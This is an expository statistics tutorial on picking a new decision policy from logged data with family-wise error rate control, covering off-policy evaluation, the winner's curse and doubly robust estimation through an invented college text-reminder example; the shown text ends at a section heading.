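# Choosing a safe new policy from logged data with family-wise error rate control

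## Why the best-looking policy in a log can be worse than the current one

Suppose an organisation repeatedly makes the same kind of decision, such as which patients to refer, which customers to show an advertisement, or which job-seekers to offer counselling, and records what it did and what happened next. It wants to know whether a different rule, or policy, would work better before trying it on anyone, since a trial takes time and a bad rule does damage while the trial runs. An analyst can often work out an answer from the old records but can also get it wrong, and the risk grows with the number of rules compared on the same records. Control of the family-wise error rate is a statistical method that keeps this risk below a limit the organisation sets in advance.

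A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, possibly at random with set probabilities. The *log*, or logged data, is a record of past situations, the actions taken under an earlier policy and the outcomes. The *baseline* is the policy that the new one must not underperform, usually the one in use. A *candidate* is a policy being considered to replace the baseline, and K is the number of candidates.

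### Whom to text

In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and the behavioural-science organisation ideas42 sent reminders to community-college students who had not yet renewed their application for federal financial aid. In the 2017 round they picked half of 25,167 students at random for extra texts and emails. About 43% of those students filed by the June deadline, against 37% of the rest. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) used the records to study which students a college should remind if it can remind only some of them. They found, without anyone having to try the rule, that targeting the students least likely to file, as organisations often do, was detrimental. The reminders did more for students with a middling or high chance of filing, who needed only a prompt.

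Now take a smaller, invented college that has 4,000 students and can afford to text half of them. Last spring it tossed a coin for each student, texted those whose toss came up heads, and logged who got a text and who filed on time. 1,600 students, or 40%, filed on time. The coin toss is the college's current policy and so its baseline. The staff think they can do better and have five candidate policies, each of which would text a different half of the students: the younger half, the half with lower grades, the half who live further away, the half who open fewer college emails, or the half taking fewer courses.

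The *value* of a policy is the average outcome it would produce if the college used it, here the share of students who would file on time. A candidate's *gain* is its value minus the baseline's value. If the true gain is negative, the candidate is *unsafe*. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024), a paper on choosing cutoffs for treatment, points out that the values are not random. Each of the five candidates has one true gain, which the college doesn't know. The log is random, because different coin tosses would have left different records.

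### Learning about one policy from records of another

The college has never used grades to decide whom to text. But because it decided by coin flip, about half of the lower-grade students got a text and about half of the higher-grade students did not. The college therefore treated roughly 2,000 of the 4,000 students as the grades policy would have. These matching students were selected by chance, so they do not differ systematically from the others in diligence or need. The analyst can therefore use their results to estimate how all 4,000 would have done under the grades policy, counting each matching student twice and ignoring the rest.

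Suppose 840 of the matching students filed, and 760 of the others. The estimated value of the grades policy is 2 × 840 / 4,000, or 42%. Its estimated gain over the coin toss is two percentage points. (The shortcut (840 − 760) / 4,000 gives the same answer.)

This is a simple case of *off-policy evaluation*, which *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) describes as estimating the value of one policy with data that a different policy collected. The *propensity* is the probability with which the logging policy took the recorded action. Here it is one half for every student, so each match counts double. If the coin had given a student only a one-in-five chance of a text, a matching text would count five times. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) explains that the method assesses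 a policy's decisions only where they match those in the historical data, so the analyst never has to guess what would have happened under an action nobody took. According to the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), the analyst must know the logging probabilities, and they must be above zero for every action. If the college had never texted a student with low grades, the log could not show how such students respond to a text.

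The estimate is noisy because the coin tosses could have come out differently. If the texts did nothing, the same 1,600 students would have filed whatever the college sent, and a coin toss would have put each of them in the matching or the non-matching group. In a typical log the two counts would differ by about 40, the square root of 1,600. Forty students out of 4,000 is one percentage point, which is the *standard error* of the estimated gain, the typical size of the error that chance alone produces.

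One percentage point of noise matters because real gains from better targeting are also small. In the New York data, Athey and colleagues estimated that reminding the half of the students with the largest predicted effects would raise filing from 36.5% to 41.2%, about 68% of the benefit of reminding everyone. Reminding a random half would get 50% of the benefit, so targeting by predicted effect was worth roughly 1.2 percentage points more than choosing at random. In a log of 4,000 students, noise is about as large as the gain the college hopes to find.

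The problem gets worse when a candidate often takes actions that the logging policy rarely took. Suppose the coin had assigned texts to only one student in twenty, and the college wanted to know the effect of texting everybody. About 200 records would match, and each would count twenty times. With the same filing rate, the standard error of the gain would be about 4.4 points instead of one. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) states that the reweighted estimate is right on average if the log covers every action the new policy might take, but that its variance grows with the weights, which can become arbitrarily large when the two policies differ a lot.

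### Testing a single candidate

An estimated gain of two points, with a standard error of one, could come from a better policy or from luck. A *test* is a rule for deciding when the evidence is strong enough to rule out luck for practical purposes. We start by assuming that the candidate is no better than the baseline. The *p-value* is the probability of evidence at least this favourable if that assumption holds. For the grades policy, it is the probability that the estimate is two or more standard errors above zero when the true gain is zero. That probability is about 2.3%, because the errors of an average over thousands of students closely follow a normal distribution.

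The *error level*, written α (some papers write δ or γ), is the highest probability the user will accept of adopting an unsafe candidate. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Multiple Comparisons*, a guide for social scientists, gives 0.05 as the usual choice. A candidate passes if its p-value is at or below α, so at 0.05 the grades policy passes. Its p-value of 2.3% is how often a worthless policy would look this good. That is different from the chance that the grades policy is unsafe, which also depends on how many worthless policies the staff tend to propose.

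A *lower confidence bound* expresses the same test in the units of the gain. It is a number computed from the log that lies below the true gain with a stated probability across possible logs. For a 95% bound, the analyst subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the estimated gain. For the grades policy, this gives 2.0 − 1.645 × 1.0, or about 0.36 percentage points. The candidate passes because this bound is above zero.

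This test works for a single candidate chosen before anyone looks at the log. If the grades policy has a true gain of zero, it passes 5% of the time. If its true gain is minus one point, it passes only when its estimate is more than 2.6 standard errors too high, which happens in about 0.4% of logs. The test is therefore most likely to wrongly pass a candidate whose true gain is exactly zero, and almost as likely to pass one whose gain is just below zero.

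### What happens with more than one candidate

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, use two policies to show how the guarantee fails. Suppose an algorithm tests both policies on all of the data, each at error level δ, and returns one if at least one seems safe. Each test wrongly labels its policy as safe with probability at most δ, but the algorithm goes wrong whenever either label is wrong, so its error rate can be as high as 2δ. If δ is 5%, the rate reaches 10% only if the two mistakes never happen in the same log. It is 9.75% if the mistakes are independent and 5% if the two policies are identical. Thomas et al. add that searches usually cover many more than two policies, which raises the rate further.

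For K independent tests of candidates whose true gain is zero, the arithmetic is short. Each candidate fails its test, as it should, with probability 1 − α. All K fail with probability $(1-\alpha)^K$. The chance that at least one passes is therefore

$$1-(1-\alpha)^K.$$

EGAP calculates a 14.2% chance of at least one false positive in three tests at the 0.05 level. For the college's five candidates, the chance that at least one useless list passes is 23%. It would be 64% if the staff had drawn up twenty lists, and 99% with a hundred.

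Tests on one log are seldom fully independent, because they reuse the same students. The effect depends on how much the candidates overlap. Two lists that pick students on unrelated characteristics, such as age and distance from campus, agree about roughly half of the students and disagree about the rest, so the shared noise cancels out. With five such lists, the chance of at least one false pass is close to the 23%. Five slightly different cutoffs on the same grade average would mostly pass or fail together, so that chance would be lower.

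The same thing shows up in the size of the estimates. Each candidate's estimate is right on average. The *largest* of the five is not, because whichever candidate had the best luck tends to end up on top. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) prints an exact formula for the sorted values of a sample from the normal curve. For the largest of K estimates that are pure noise, measured in standard errors, it comes to

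$$K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the height of the normal curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. With K = 5 the integral is about 1.16. If all five of the college's lists are exactly as good as a coin toss, the best-looking one will still, on average, appear to raise filing by 1.16 percentage points, about what good targeting achieved in New York.

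| Candidates, all with zero gain | Chance that at least one passes at α = 0.05 | Average of the largest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |

A candidate passes the uncorrected test if its estimated improvement over the current policy exceeds 1.645 standard errors. With twenty candidates that are only as good as the current policy, the largest estimate exceeds that threshold on average.

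So the p-value of the grades policy depends on how the college picked it. If the staff had settled on grades beforehand, a worthless policy would look this good 2.3% of the time. If they ran all five lists and grades came out on top, the relevant probability is the roughly 11% chance that the best of five worthless lists reaches two standard errors. For the best of twenty, it is about 37%.

### The winner's curse

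Economists know this effect from auctions as the *winner's curse*. Bidders estimate an object's worth with some error, and the highest bid tends to come from someone who estimated too high. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* describes how the winner ends up with an object worth less than the price paid, and mentions bidding for oil leases as an application from 1971. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, trace the idea from there into management, where Harrison and March wrote about postdecision surprise in 1984 and Smith and Winkler about the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. The three terms refer to much the same mathematics.

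The winner's curse can do two kinds of harm. The first is an overstated gain, as when the college budgets for 80 extra filings and gets 20. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) measures this as the difference between the winner's estimated value and its true value. The second is *regret*, the loss from choosing the wrong policy, which equals the true value of the best option minus the true value of the option chosen. Regret depends only on which policy the college picks, not on that policy's estimated value.

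A small table by Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, sets the two side by side. It covers three alternatives with equally spaced true values and estimates whose standard error is one. With no spacing at all, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average, yet the choice cannot do any harm, since the three are equally good. With true values one standard error apart, the decision-maker picks the right alternative 73% of the time and still overestimates it by 0.54. At two standard errors apart the figures are 92% and 0.21. (The original 2006 paper had put the overestimate at one standard error apart at 0.22. A simulation error had made the problem look less than half as bad as it was.)

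Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is over-optimism and that the optimizer's decisions need not be bad. That is a fair point when all the options compete on equal terms. If the college must adopt one of its five lists, and nothing else is known about them, the list with the highest estimate is still the best bet. Berman and colleagues likewise recommend simply choosing the highest estimate to minimise regret.

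This overstatement can lead to a bad decision because the college can also keep its coin toss. The current policy's estimated value is the filing rate in the log, which selection does not inflate, while the estimate for the best-looking of five candidates is likely to be too high. Suppose one of the five lists is truly one point better than the coin toss and the other four are one point worse. If the estimates have independent errors of one point, one of the worse lists ranks first in about 21% of logs. With nineteen worse lists instead of four, a college that adopts whichever list ranks first would replace its policy with a worse one in about 44% of logs, even though one of the candidates is an improvement.

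The best-looking policy is more likely to be worse than the current one when the current one is already good. Berman and colleagues describe the "champion-challenger" situation, in which a firm has already tuned its default, so most challengers probably have no effect. If so, most of the apparent winners are noise. In a simulation by Cho and colleagues where no policy could beat the baseline, picking the cutoff with the largest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time.

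Fresh data would expose an overstated gain, and statisticians also have several ways to shrink the best-looking policy's estimate without fresh data. Bastani and colleagues object in their 2025 paper that such corrections only improve the evaluation and do not find a better policy if the chosen one is ineffective. For an organisation mainly worried about making things worse, a safeguard that controls whether it switches policies at all is more useful.

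### The family-wise error rate

The *family-wise error rate* (FWER), an idea John Tukey developed in 1953, is the probability that at least one unsafe candidate passes its test. The "family" is the set of tests that feed into one decision, here the college's five. If all five lists are slightly worse than the coin toss and the college tests each at 5%, its family-wise error rate is about 23%. To control the rate at 5%, the college must make the individual tests strict enough that the probability of any false pass is at most 5%, no matter which candidates are unsafe.

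A college that does this, and adopts only a candidate that passed, has at most a 5% risk of replacing its current policy with a worse one, however many candidates it tried. But doing this also makes truly better candidates fail more often, so the college will sometimes keep its coin toss, or move only a little away from it, when a better policy was on the list.

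## State the guarantee before testing: baseline, margin, candidates and error level

Before anyone looks at the outcomes in the log, the college has to write down what it wants to guarantee. That takes five entries.

| To fix in advance | The college's entry |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The coin toss, which texts each student with probability one half |
| Tolerated loss | None |
| Outcome | The share of students who file by the deadline |
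| Candidates | Five lists: younger, lower grades, further away, fewer emails opened, fewer courses |
| Error level α | 5% for the whole decision |

*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), from the US drug regulator, the FDA, similarly tells companies that test medicines to specify all their main outcomes and analyses in advance, and warns that later changes to the plan can bring back the problem of multiple tests. If the five entries aren't fixed in advance, a person could adjust any of them afterwards to get a favourite candidate through. Suppose one list has an estimated gain of 1.2 points, which puts its lower bound at about −0.4, and it fails. If the college then decides that it can accept a loss of half a point, the list passes, but the 5% error level no longer describes the procedure that the college followed.

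An organisation can change its terms if it then tests the policy on fresh data. Bi, Pinilla and Zhu (2026), in *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens*, studied when a laboratory should let a learned rule replace its fixed plan for follow-up measurements. In one archive, no version of the rule met their original limit of 95% confidence that at most 35% of the measurements it requested would be unnecessary. They relaxed this to a best estimate of at most 45%, relaxed a second criterion, and tested the rule on unopened records. The rule met the new terms by requesting every measurement on offer, and the 95% upper bound on the unnecessary share was 66%. The test was fair, but it supported a much weaker claim than they had set out to make.

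The baseline should be whatever the organisation would do if no candidate passed. In another of Bi and colleagues' analyses, a learned rule appeared to gain 0.0055 units of value over a convenient reference action, but it lost 0.0008 against the best fixed action, which was the real fallback.

The candidate list should contain every policy the college might adopt based on this log, including any that someone tried on the log and dropped.

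There is no formula for choosing α. The FDA guidance gives 2.5% as the usual limit on a false finding of benefit. *Adjusting for Multiple Comparisons* (2020), from the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences, allows 5% across all the hypotheses behind a single policy decision. Cho and colleagues tried levels from 1% to 20% in their simulations. A lower level makes sense where a bad policy would do more damage or be harder to reverse. The level applies to one decision at a time, so if the college runs a new search every spring at 5%, its chance of at least one bad switch in ten years can reach 40%.

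### A fixed number or the gain over the baseline

A test can compare a candidate policy with a fixed performance threshold or with the baseline policy. Thomas and colleagues let the user choose the threshold, and their algorithm limits the probability of returning a policy whose true performance is below it. If no candidate passes, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". Cho and colleagues compare each candidate with the baseline policy and estimate the difference in performance using the same log for both.

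The college could try the first approach with last spring's filing rate of 40% as its number. The grades policy has an estimated value of 42%, with a standard error of about 1.3 points because the estimate depends on both the coin tosses and which students happened to enrol that year. Its 95% lower bound is therefore 39.9%, and the policy narrowly fails. It passes on the second approach, because its estimated *gain* has a standard error of only one point and a lower bound of 0.36 points. The gain has a smaller standard error because an unusually diligent class raises the estimates for both policies, and much of that noise cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

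Using a fixed number as the baseline can also make the test too lenient. Suppose the 40% came from a different group of 4,000 students who were also texted by coin toss. That figure has a standard error of about 0.8 points and may be too low by chance. If the college treats it as exact, a candidate no better than the coin toss will pass in about 8% of cases instead of 5%. Cho and colleagues make this objection to the method of Thomas and colleagues, which ignores uncertainty about the baseline's value.

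A fixed number is the right bar when the college has to meet one, for instance if a funder has made its grant conditional on a 40% filing rate. A college that only wants to avoid making things worse should test the gain, as the rest of the example does.

### The formal definition and the burden of proof

Write $V(\pi)$ for the value of a policy, $\pi_0$ for the baseline and $m$ for the tolerated loss. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy in force once the procedure has finished, which is the baseline if no candidate passed. The procedure is *safe* at level α if

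$$P\big(V(\hat\pi) < V(\pi_0) - m\big) \le \alpha$$

in every situation that its assumptions allow. The probability is again over possible logs. Cho and colleagues use this definition with $m = 0$, and require the limit to hold as the log grows large, however the procedure selects its policy.

Statisticians call the starting assumption of each test, that the candidate is no better than the baseline, its *null hypothesis*. It stands until the data contradict it. In symbols it is

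$$H_k:\; V(\pi_k) - V(\pi_0) \le -m.$$

With $m = 0$, this covers candidates that are worse than the baseline and candidates that are exactly as good. Only the worse ones are unsafe, but the test limits false passes for both.

A positive $m$ gives what medical statisticians call a *non-inferiority* test. Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, describes it as accepting a new treatment if it is not worse than the standard one by more than a margin set beforehand. The college might want this if one of its lists were much cheaper to run. A margin of half a point would raise the chance that an equally good list passes from 5% to about 13%, and a margin of one point would raise it to 26%, but the college would have to accept that a policy it adopts may truly be worse by up to the margin. An organisation with high switching costs could instead require a minimum gain, as in some vaccine trials where,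 according to the FDA guidance, the developer has to show an effect of at least some minimum size.

The null hypothesis puts the burden of proof on the new policy. Suppose the college instead adopted every list except those the logged data showed to be worse. With a standard error of one point, it would adopt a list that truly loses one point in 74% of logs, and a list that makes no difference in 95%. In a small log, most comparisons are inconclusive, so the decision usually depends on where the burden of proof lies. An organisation has reason to favour the current policy when it knows roughly what that policy does and when switching would be expensive or disruptive. The case is weaker for a baseline that nobody chose on its merits, such as a coin toss.

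A candidate that fails the test may still be better than the baseline. Hemerik stresses that someone who does not reject a null hypothesis makes no claim, and the FDA guidance mentions too small a sample as one reason a real effect can go undetected. A list that truly gains one point fails in 74% of the college's possible logs, even with no correction for the other four.

### Any choice among the passing candidates is safe

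Suppose the college has made its five tests strict enough to hold the family-wise error rate at 5%, and two lists pass. It can choose the one with the higher estimate, the cheaper one, or the one the dean prefers, without any further correction.

To prove this, call a log *misleading* if at least one unsafe candidate passes its test on it. The family-wise error rate is the probability of a misleading log. On every other log all the passing candidates are safe, so the college does no harm whichever one it takes. If none passes, it keeps the coin toss, which is no worse than itself. The college can therefore adopt an unsafe policy only when the log is misleading, and

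$$P(\text{adopt an unsafe policy}) \le P(\text{an unsafe candidate passes}) = \text{FWER} \le \alpha.$$

The argument does not depend on how the college chooses. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) prove the same result for tuning trained prediction models, where the candidates are possible settings of the model. They point out that the user can even pick the setting that looks best on the data used for the tests. Picking the best-looking of five lists caused the trouble earlier, when the lists were untested, but it is harmless here because the tests have already limited the chance that there is anything bad to pick.

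The guarantee holds only if the college chooses among candidates that passed. The college cannot adopt a list that narrowly failed, even if that list looks promising in other ways.

If the college picks the passing list with the highest estimate, its risk of choosing an unsafe list is often below the family-wise error rate, because even when a misleading log lets an unsafe list pass, a safe list may have the highest estimate. The risk would equal that rate if the college chose an unsafe list whenever one passed, so the college needs the family-wise guarantee if it wants to be free to choose any passing list. The guarantee covers only the decision to switch, and the winner's curse can still inflate the chosen list's estimated gain.

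### The limit has to hold whichever candidates are unsafe

Each of the five lists is either safe or unsafe, which makes 32 possible combinations, and the college does not know which one is true. Hemerik defines *weak* control as limiting the error rate only when all the null hypotheses are true, which here means that no list beats the coin toss. *Strong* control limits the error rate regardless of how many are true.

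A plausible procedure shows why weak control is not enough. The college first runs one overall test, at the 5% level, of whether any of the five lists beats the coin toss. If that test rejects, the college passes every list whose own p-value is at or below 5%. When all five lists are useless, the overall test ends the search in 95% of logs, so the error rate is at most 5%.

Suppose the distance list truly gains six points and the other four lists are very slightly worse than the coin toss. The distance list's gain is large enough that the overall test almost always succeeds. Each of the other four is then checked only by its own uncorrected test, and if these tests are independent, at least one of the four passes in about 19% of logs. A college that took the cheapest passing list could easily end up with one that is worse than the coin toss.

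A guarantee that holds only when no candidate is better is not enough, because an organisation searches in the hope that some are. In its guidance, the FDA therefore aims to limit false favourable conclusions "regardless of which and how many" outcomes a drug leaves unchanged. The proof above also needs strong control, because it assumes nothing about the other candidates.

### One policy that must meet several requirements

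Running more tests does not always require a correction. Suppose the college has a single candidate, the grades list, and will adopt it only if it both raises filing and does not increase the number of students who block the college's messages. The college can test each requirement at the full 5%.

If the policy violates a requirement, the college can wrongly approve it only when it passes every test, including the test of that requirement. It passes that test with probability at most α, and the other tests can only make approval less likely. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) credits the argument to Berger, who observed in 1982 that there is only one opportunity for a wrong rejection. If there are several candidates and the college may adopt any of them, each unsafe one adds another opportunity, and the probabilities can add up.

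Many decisions combine the two structures. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses for product changes. At least one *success metric*, such as minutes of music played, must improve, and no *guardrail metric*, such as minutes of podcasts played, may fall by more than a set margin. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with two success metrics and ten guardrails. Only the success metrics need to share the 5%, so each of them is tested at 2.5% and each guardrail at the full 5%. Dividing the 5% among all twelve tests would leave about 0.4% for each.

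Schultzberg's conclusion holds, but his informal reason for it is too loose. He argues that a false pass on a guardrail does no harm if a success metric has truly improved, because releasing the change is then correct. Releasing it would still be wrong if people had stopped listening to podcasts. The conclusion holds because the risk of a wrong release is at most 5% in either of two cases. If no success metric has improved, a release requires a false pass on at least one of the two success metrics, which has a probability of at most 2.5% + 2.5%. If a guardrail has truly fallen too far, a release requires a false pass on that guardrail, which has a probability of at most 5%.

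Extra requirements reduce *power*, the probability that a truly better candidate passes. If a good policy has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes them all only 35% of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues respond by planning larger experiments. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions another remedy, raising the error level of the individual tests. This would break the guarantee when a policy violates one requirement and comfortably meets the others, since approval then depends almost entirely on the test of the violated requirement.

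Bi and colleagues show how strict such a requirement can be. In a second archive, of microscope images, they set seven criteria for a rule that chose which chemical compounds to image again. They froze the rule before opening the final records, and it met six of the seven. The criterion it failed again capped the unnecessary share of the requested measurements at 35%. The rule's estimated share was 34.6%, but the 95% upper bound was 38.0%, so they kept the fixed plan. The rule had selected 595 compounds. With the same estimated share, it would have needed to select roughly 43,000 to bring the bound down to 35%.

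When several candidates must each meet several requirements, the analyst can use each candidate's largest p-value as its overall p-value. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this is valid. If the grades list had a p-value of 0.023 for filing and 0.004 for blocked messages, its overall p-value would be 0.023. The college then corrects for five candidates, however many requirements each must meet.

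### How many adopted policies are bad

With an error level of 5%, at most 5% of searches should end in the adoption of a bad policy, counting searches that end with no change. The share of adopted policies that are bad can therefore be higher than 5%.

Take 1,000 searches at α = 5%. Suppose 100 of them contain a real improvement, and the procedure finds it 30% of the time. That gives 30 good adoptions. The other 900 contain no improvement, and 5% of them produce a false pass, which gives 45 bad ones. The share of adoptions that are wrong is

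$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.05}{0.90 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.045}{0.075} = 60\%.$$

The procedure met its guarantee, since only 45 of the 1,000 searches led to a bad policy. But it adopted a policy in only 75 searches, so 45 of those 75 adoptions were bad. Hemerik describes the extreme case, in which all the null hypotheses are true and anything that passes is therefore a false positive.

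The share depends heavily on how often there is something to find and on power.

| Searches that contain a real improvement | Wrong adoptions at 30% power | Wrong adoptions at 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 36% |
| 30% | 28% | 13% |
| 50% | 14% | 6% |

The top row is realistic for a mature product. Kohavi (2022), in slides on online experiments, lists success rates of 10% for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for Airbnb's search. At a 10% success rate, he puts the risk that a positive result is false at 22%, which matches the formula with 80% power and an error level of 2.5%. *False Discovery in A/B Testing* uses 4,964 effects from 2,766 website experiments to estimate that about 70% of the effects were truly zero and that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were false.

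Lowering α has a limited benefit because it also reduces the number of good adoptions. If the test of a single candidate has 30% power at the 5% level, it has about 11% at the 1% level. In the example, the share of adoptions that are wrong would fall from 60% to 44%, and the organisation would miss nearly nine in ten real improvements.

The 60% also assumes that the bad candidates are only just worse than the baseline. If each of the 900 searches tested one candidate that was a full point worse, which passes in only about 0.4% of logs, about 11% of adoptions would be wrong. So when a high share of adoptions are wrong, the wrongly adopted policies tend to do little harm, although the organisation has still paid for changes that brought no benefit.

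### An average gain can hide losses

Value is an average over everyone the policy affects, so a safe policy can still leave some of them worse off. The coin toss texts half of the lower-grade students and half of the higher-grade students. The grades policy texts only the lower-grade students, and all of them. Suppose a text raises the chance of filing by ten points for a lower-grade student and by two points for a higher-grade one. Switching to the grades policy then adds 100 filings among the 2,000 lower-grade students and loses 20 among the 2,000 higher-grade students. The net gain is 80 filings, or two points, and the policy is safe by the definition above.

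If the college will not accept that loss, it has to add a requirement for the higher-grade students before it opens the log. The requirement needs a margin, because any policy that takes useful texts away from a group will harm that group somewhat. Since the grades policy would have to meet this requirement as well as raise filing overall, the college can test the requirement at the full α.

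## Estimate each candidate's gain over the baseline and test it

The analyst now needs each candidate's estimated gain and its standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate. The gains of the college's five lists all have the same standard error, about one point, because each list changes the decision for every student. To see how standard errors can differ, suppose the college had written down five other candidates instead, A to E. A donor pays for extra texts, and each candidate guarantees a text to one group of students and leaves everyone else to the coin toss. Candidate A's group is the 160 students who have started but not finished their renewal form.

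### Weight each outcome by how much the two policies differ

Each row of the log holds a student's details x, the action a that the college took, and the outcome r, which is 1 if the student filed and 0 if not. The propensity of the action is p(a|x). The candidate would have taken the same action with probability π(a|x), and the baseline with probability π₀(a|x). The *importance-weighted* estimate of the gain is the average, over all rows, of

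$$r\,\frac{\pi(a|x)-\pi_0(a|x)}{p(a|x)}.$$

Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, derive it by writing the values of both policies as averages over the same log and subtracting one from the other. The estimate is right on average because action a turns up in the log with probability p(a|x), which cancels the division:

$$\sum_a p(a|x)\,\frac{\pi(a|x)-\pi_0(a|x)}{p(a|x)}\,E[r|x,a]=\sum_a \big(\pi(a|x)-\pi_0(a|x)\big)\,E[r|x,a].$$

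The right-hand side is the true gain among students with details x. This requires that the propensities are known and above zero, and that nothing outside the log influenced both the action and the outcome.

Here are four rows of the college's log, with candidate A's probabilities filled in.

| Student | In A's group | Logged action | Filed | π | π₀ | p | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
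| 1 | yes | text | yes | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | yes | no text | yes | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | yes | text | no | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | no | text | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Student 4 filed, but A would toss a coin for this student just as the baseline does, so the row adds nothing to the estimated gain. Only rows where the two policies differ can contribute. Cho and colleagues use the same fact for policies that treat everyone above a cutoff. Only people whose scores lie between the old and new cutoffs enter their estimate.

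Suppose the coin toss assigned a text to 80 of the 160 students in A's group, and 42 of those 80 filed, compared with 22 of the other 80. The contributions add up to 42 − 22 = 20. Dividing by 4,000 students gives an estimated gain of 0.50 percentage points.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the contributions divided by the square root of the number of rows. Because each contribution is +1, −1 or 0, this is roughly the square root of the number of non-zero rows, divided by 4,000. There are 64 such rows, so the standard error is about 8 / 4,000, or 0.20 points. The 3,840 students outside the group add no noise, so A's standard error is a fifth of what it was for the lists.

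An analyst could instead compute a separate interval for each policy's value and check whether the two overlap. Jeunen and Ustimenko show how much this can lose. In one of their simulations the true gain was 0.005, and the separate intervals overlapped in every setting they tried, so that method never found the difference. Intervals for the gain itself did find it. The advantage depends on the two policies sharing records, though. The estimated gain is less noisy than the candidate's estimated value only if

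$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat V(\pi_0)\big) < 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat V(\pi),\hat V(\pi_0)\big).$$

Two policies that never choose the same action use different rows, and their difference is noisier than either value alone.

*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports a test of this kind of reweighting by a team working on the Bing search engine. The team randomly varied the score an advertisement needed to appear in a prominent position, and logged 22 million results pages over five weeks. From that log they estimated the effect of lowering the required score by about 18%. They also lowered it by that much on a separate random share of the traffic. The estimates for advertisements shown, clicks and revenue closely matched what they measured there. The intervals widened sharply for scores outside the range they had tried.

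### Add a model of the outcome

Weighting uses only the outcomes in the log. An analyst who can predict outcomes, even roughly, can usually reduce the noise. The simplest way to use a prediction model is to average its predictions instead of the logged outcomes. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) call this the *direct method* in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*. It has little noise, but any systematic error in the model directly biases the estimate.

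The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and then corrects them with the weighted errors that the model made on the log. Write r̂(x,a) for the predicted outcome of action a, and r̂(x,π) for the average prediction under policy π. Subtracting Dudík and colleagues' formula for the baseline from the one for the candidate gives this contribution for each row:

$$\hat r(x,\pi)-\hat r(x,\pi_0)+\frac{\pi(a|x)-\pi_0(a|x)}{p(a|x)}\,\big(r-\hat r(x,a)\big).$$

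Suppose a model predicts that students in A's group have a 50% chance of filing if they get a text and a 30% chance if they don't. Under the coin toss they would have a 40% chance, so the predicted gain from A is 0.10 per student. Student 1 got a text and filed, which is 0.50 above the prediction, and contributes 0.10 + 0.50 = 0.60. Student 2 filed without a text and contributes 0.10 − 0.70 = −0.60. Student 3 got a text but didn't file, and contributes 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40. A student who neither got a text nor filed contributes 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.40.

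The contributions still add up to 20 over the whole group, so the estimated gain is again 0.50 points. But the standard error falls from 0.20 to 0.155, because contributions of ±0.6 and ±0.4 vary less than a mixture of ±1 and 0.

A bad model does not bias this estimate as long as the propensities are right, but it can make the estimate less precise. If the model predicted that every student files, with or without a text, the estimate would still be 0.50, but the standard error would rise to 0.245, which is higher than with no model. The estimate stays exactly the same here because exactly half of the group got a text. With a different split, it would change a little but remain right on average. Jeunen and Ustimenko warn that a model can take substantial resources to build and that improvements are not guaranteed.

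Dudík and colleagues show that the estimator's bias depends on the error in the propensities multiplied by the error in the model. It is called "doubly robust" because the bias vanishes if either one is correct. If the recorded propensities are 10% off and the model's predictions are five percentage points off, a policy's estimated value is wrong by about half a point. With weighting alone and a filing rate of 40%, the same propensity error would make the estimate wrong by four points.

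The analyst has to fit the model on different rows from those used to correct its predictions. Otherwise a flexible model can memorise the outcomes, which makes its errors look smaller than they are. The usual solution is to split the log into, say, five parts and predict the outcomes in each part with a model fitted on the other four, so that every row still counts towards the estimate.

Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine public datasets in which the best action for every case was known. They hid the result of all but one randomly chosen action per case and repeated this 500 times. The direct method was badly biased, because their simple linear model did not fit. The other two methods were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error. In Cho and colleagues' simulations, doubly robust tests at the 5% level passed candidates more than twice as often as a t-test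 on weighted outcomes when the outcome model had the right form. On French job-counselling data, where nobody knew the right form, they passed about 50% more often. (Part of the difference comes from how the two procedures pick the cutoffs to test.)

The analyst should choose between these estimates before seeing the results, because picking the more favourable one would be another search over the same log. For the college's five candidates, we keep the plain weighted estimate, which a reader can check by hand.

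### When each person gets several decisions

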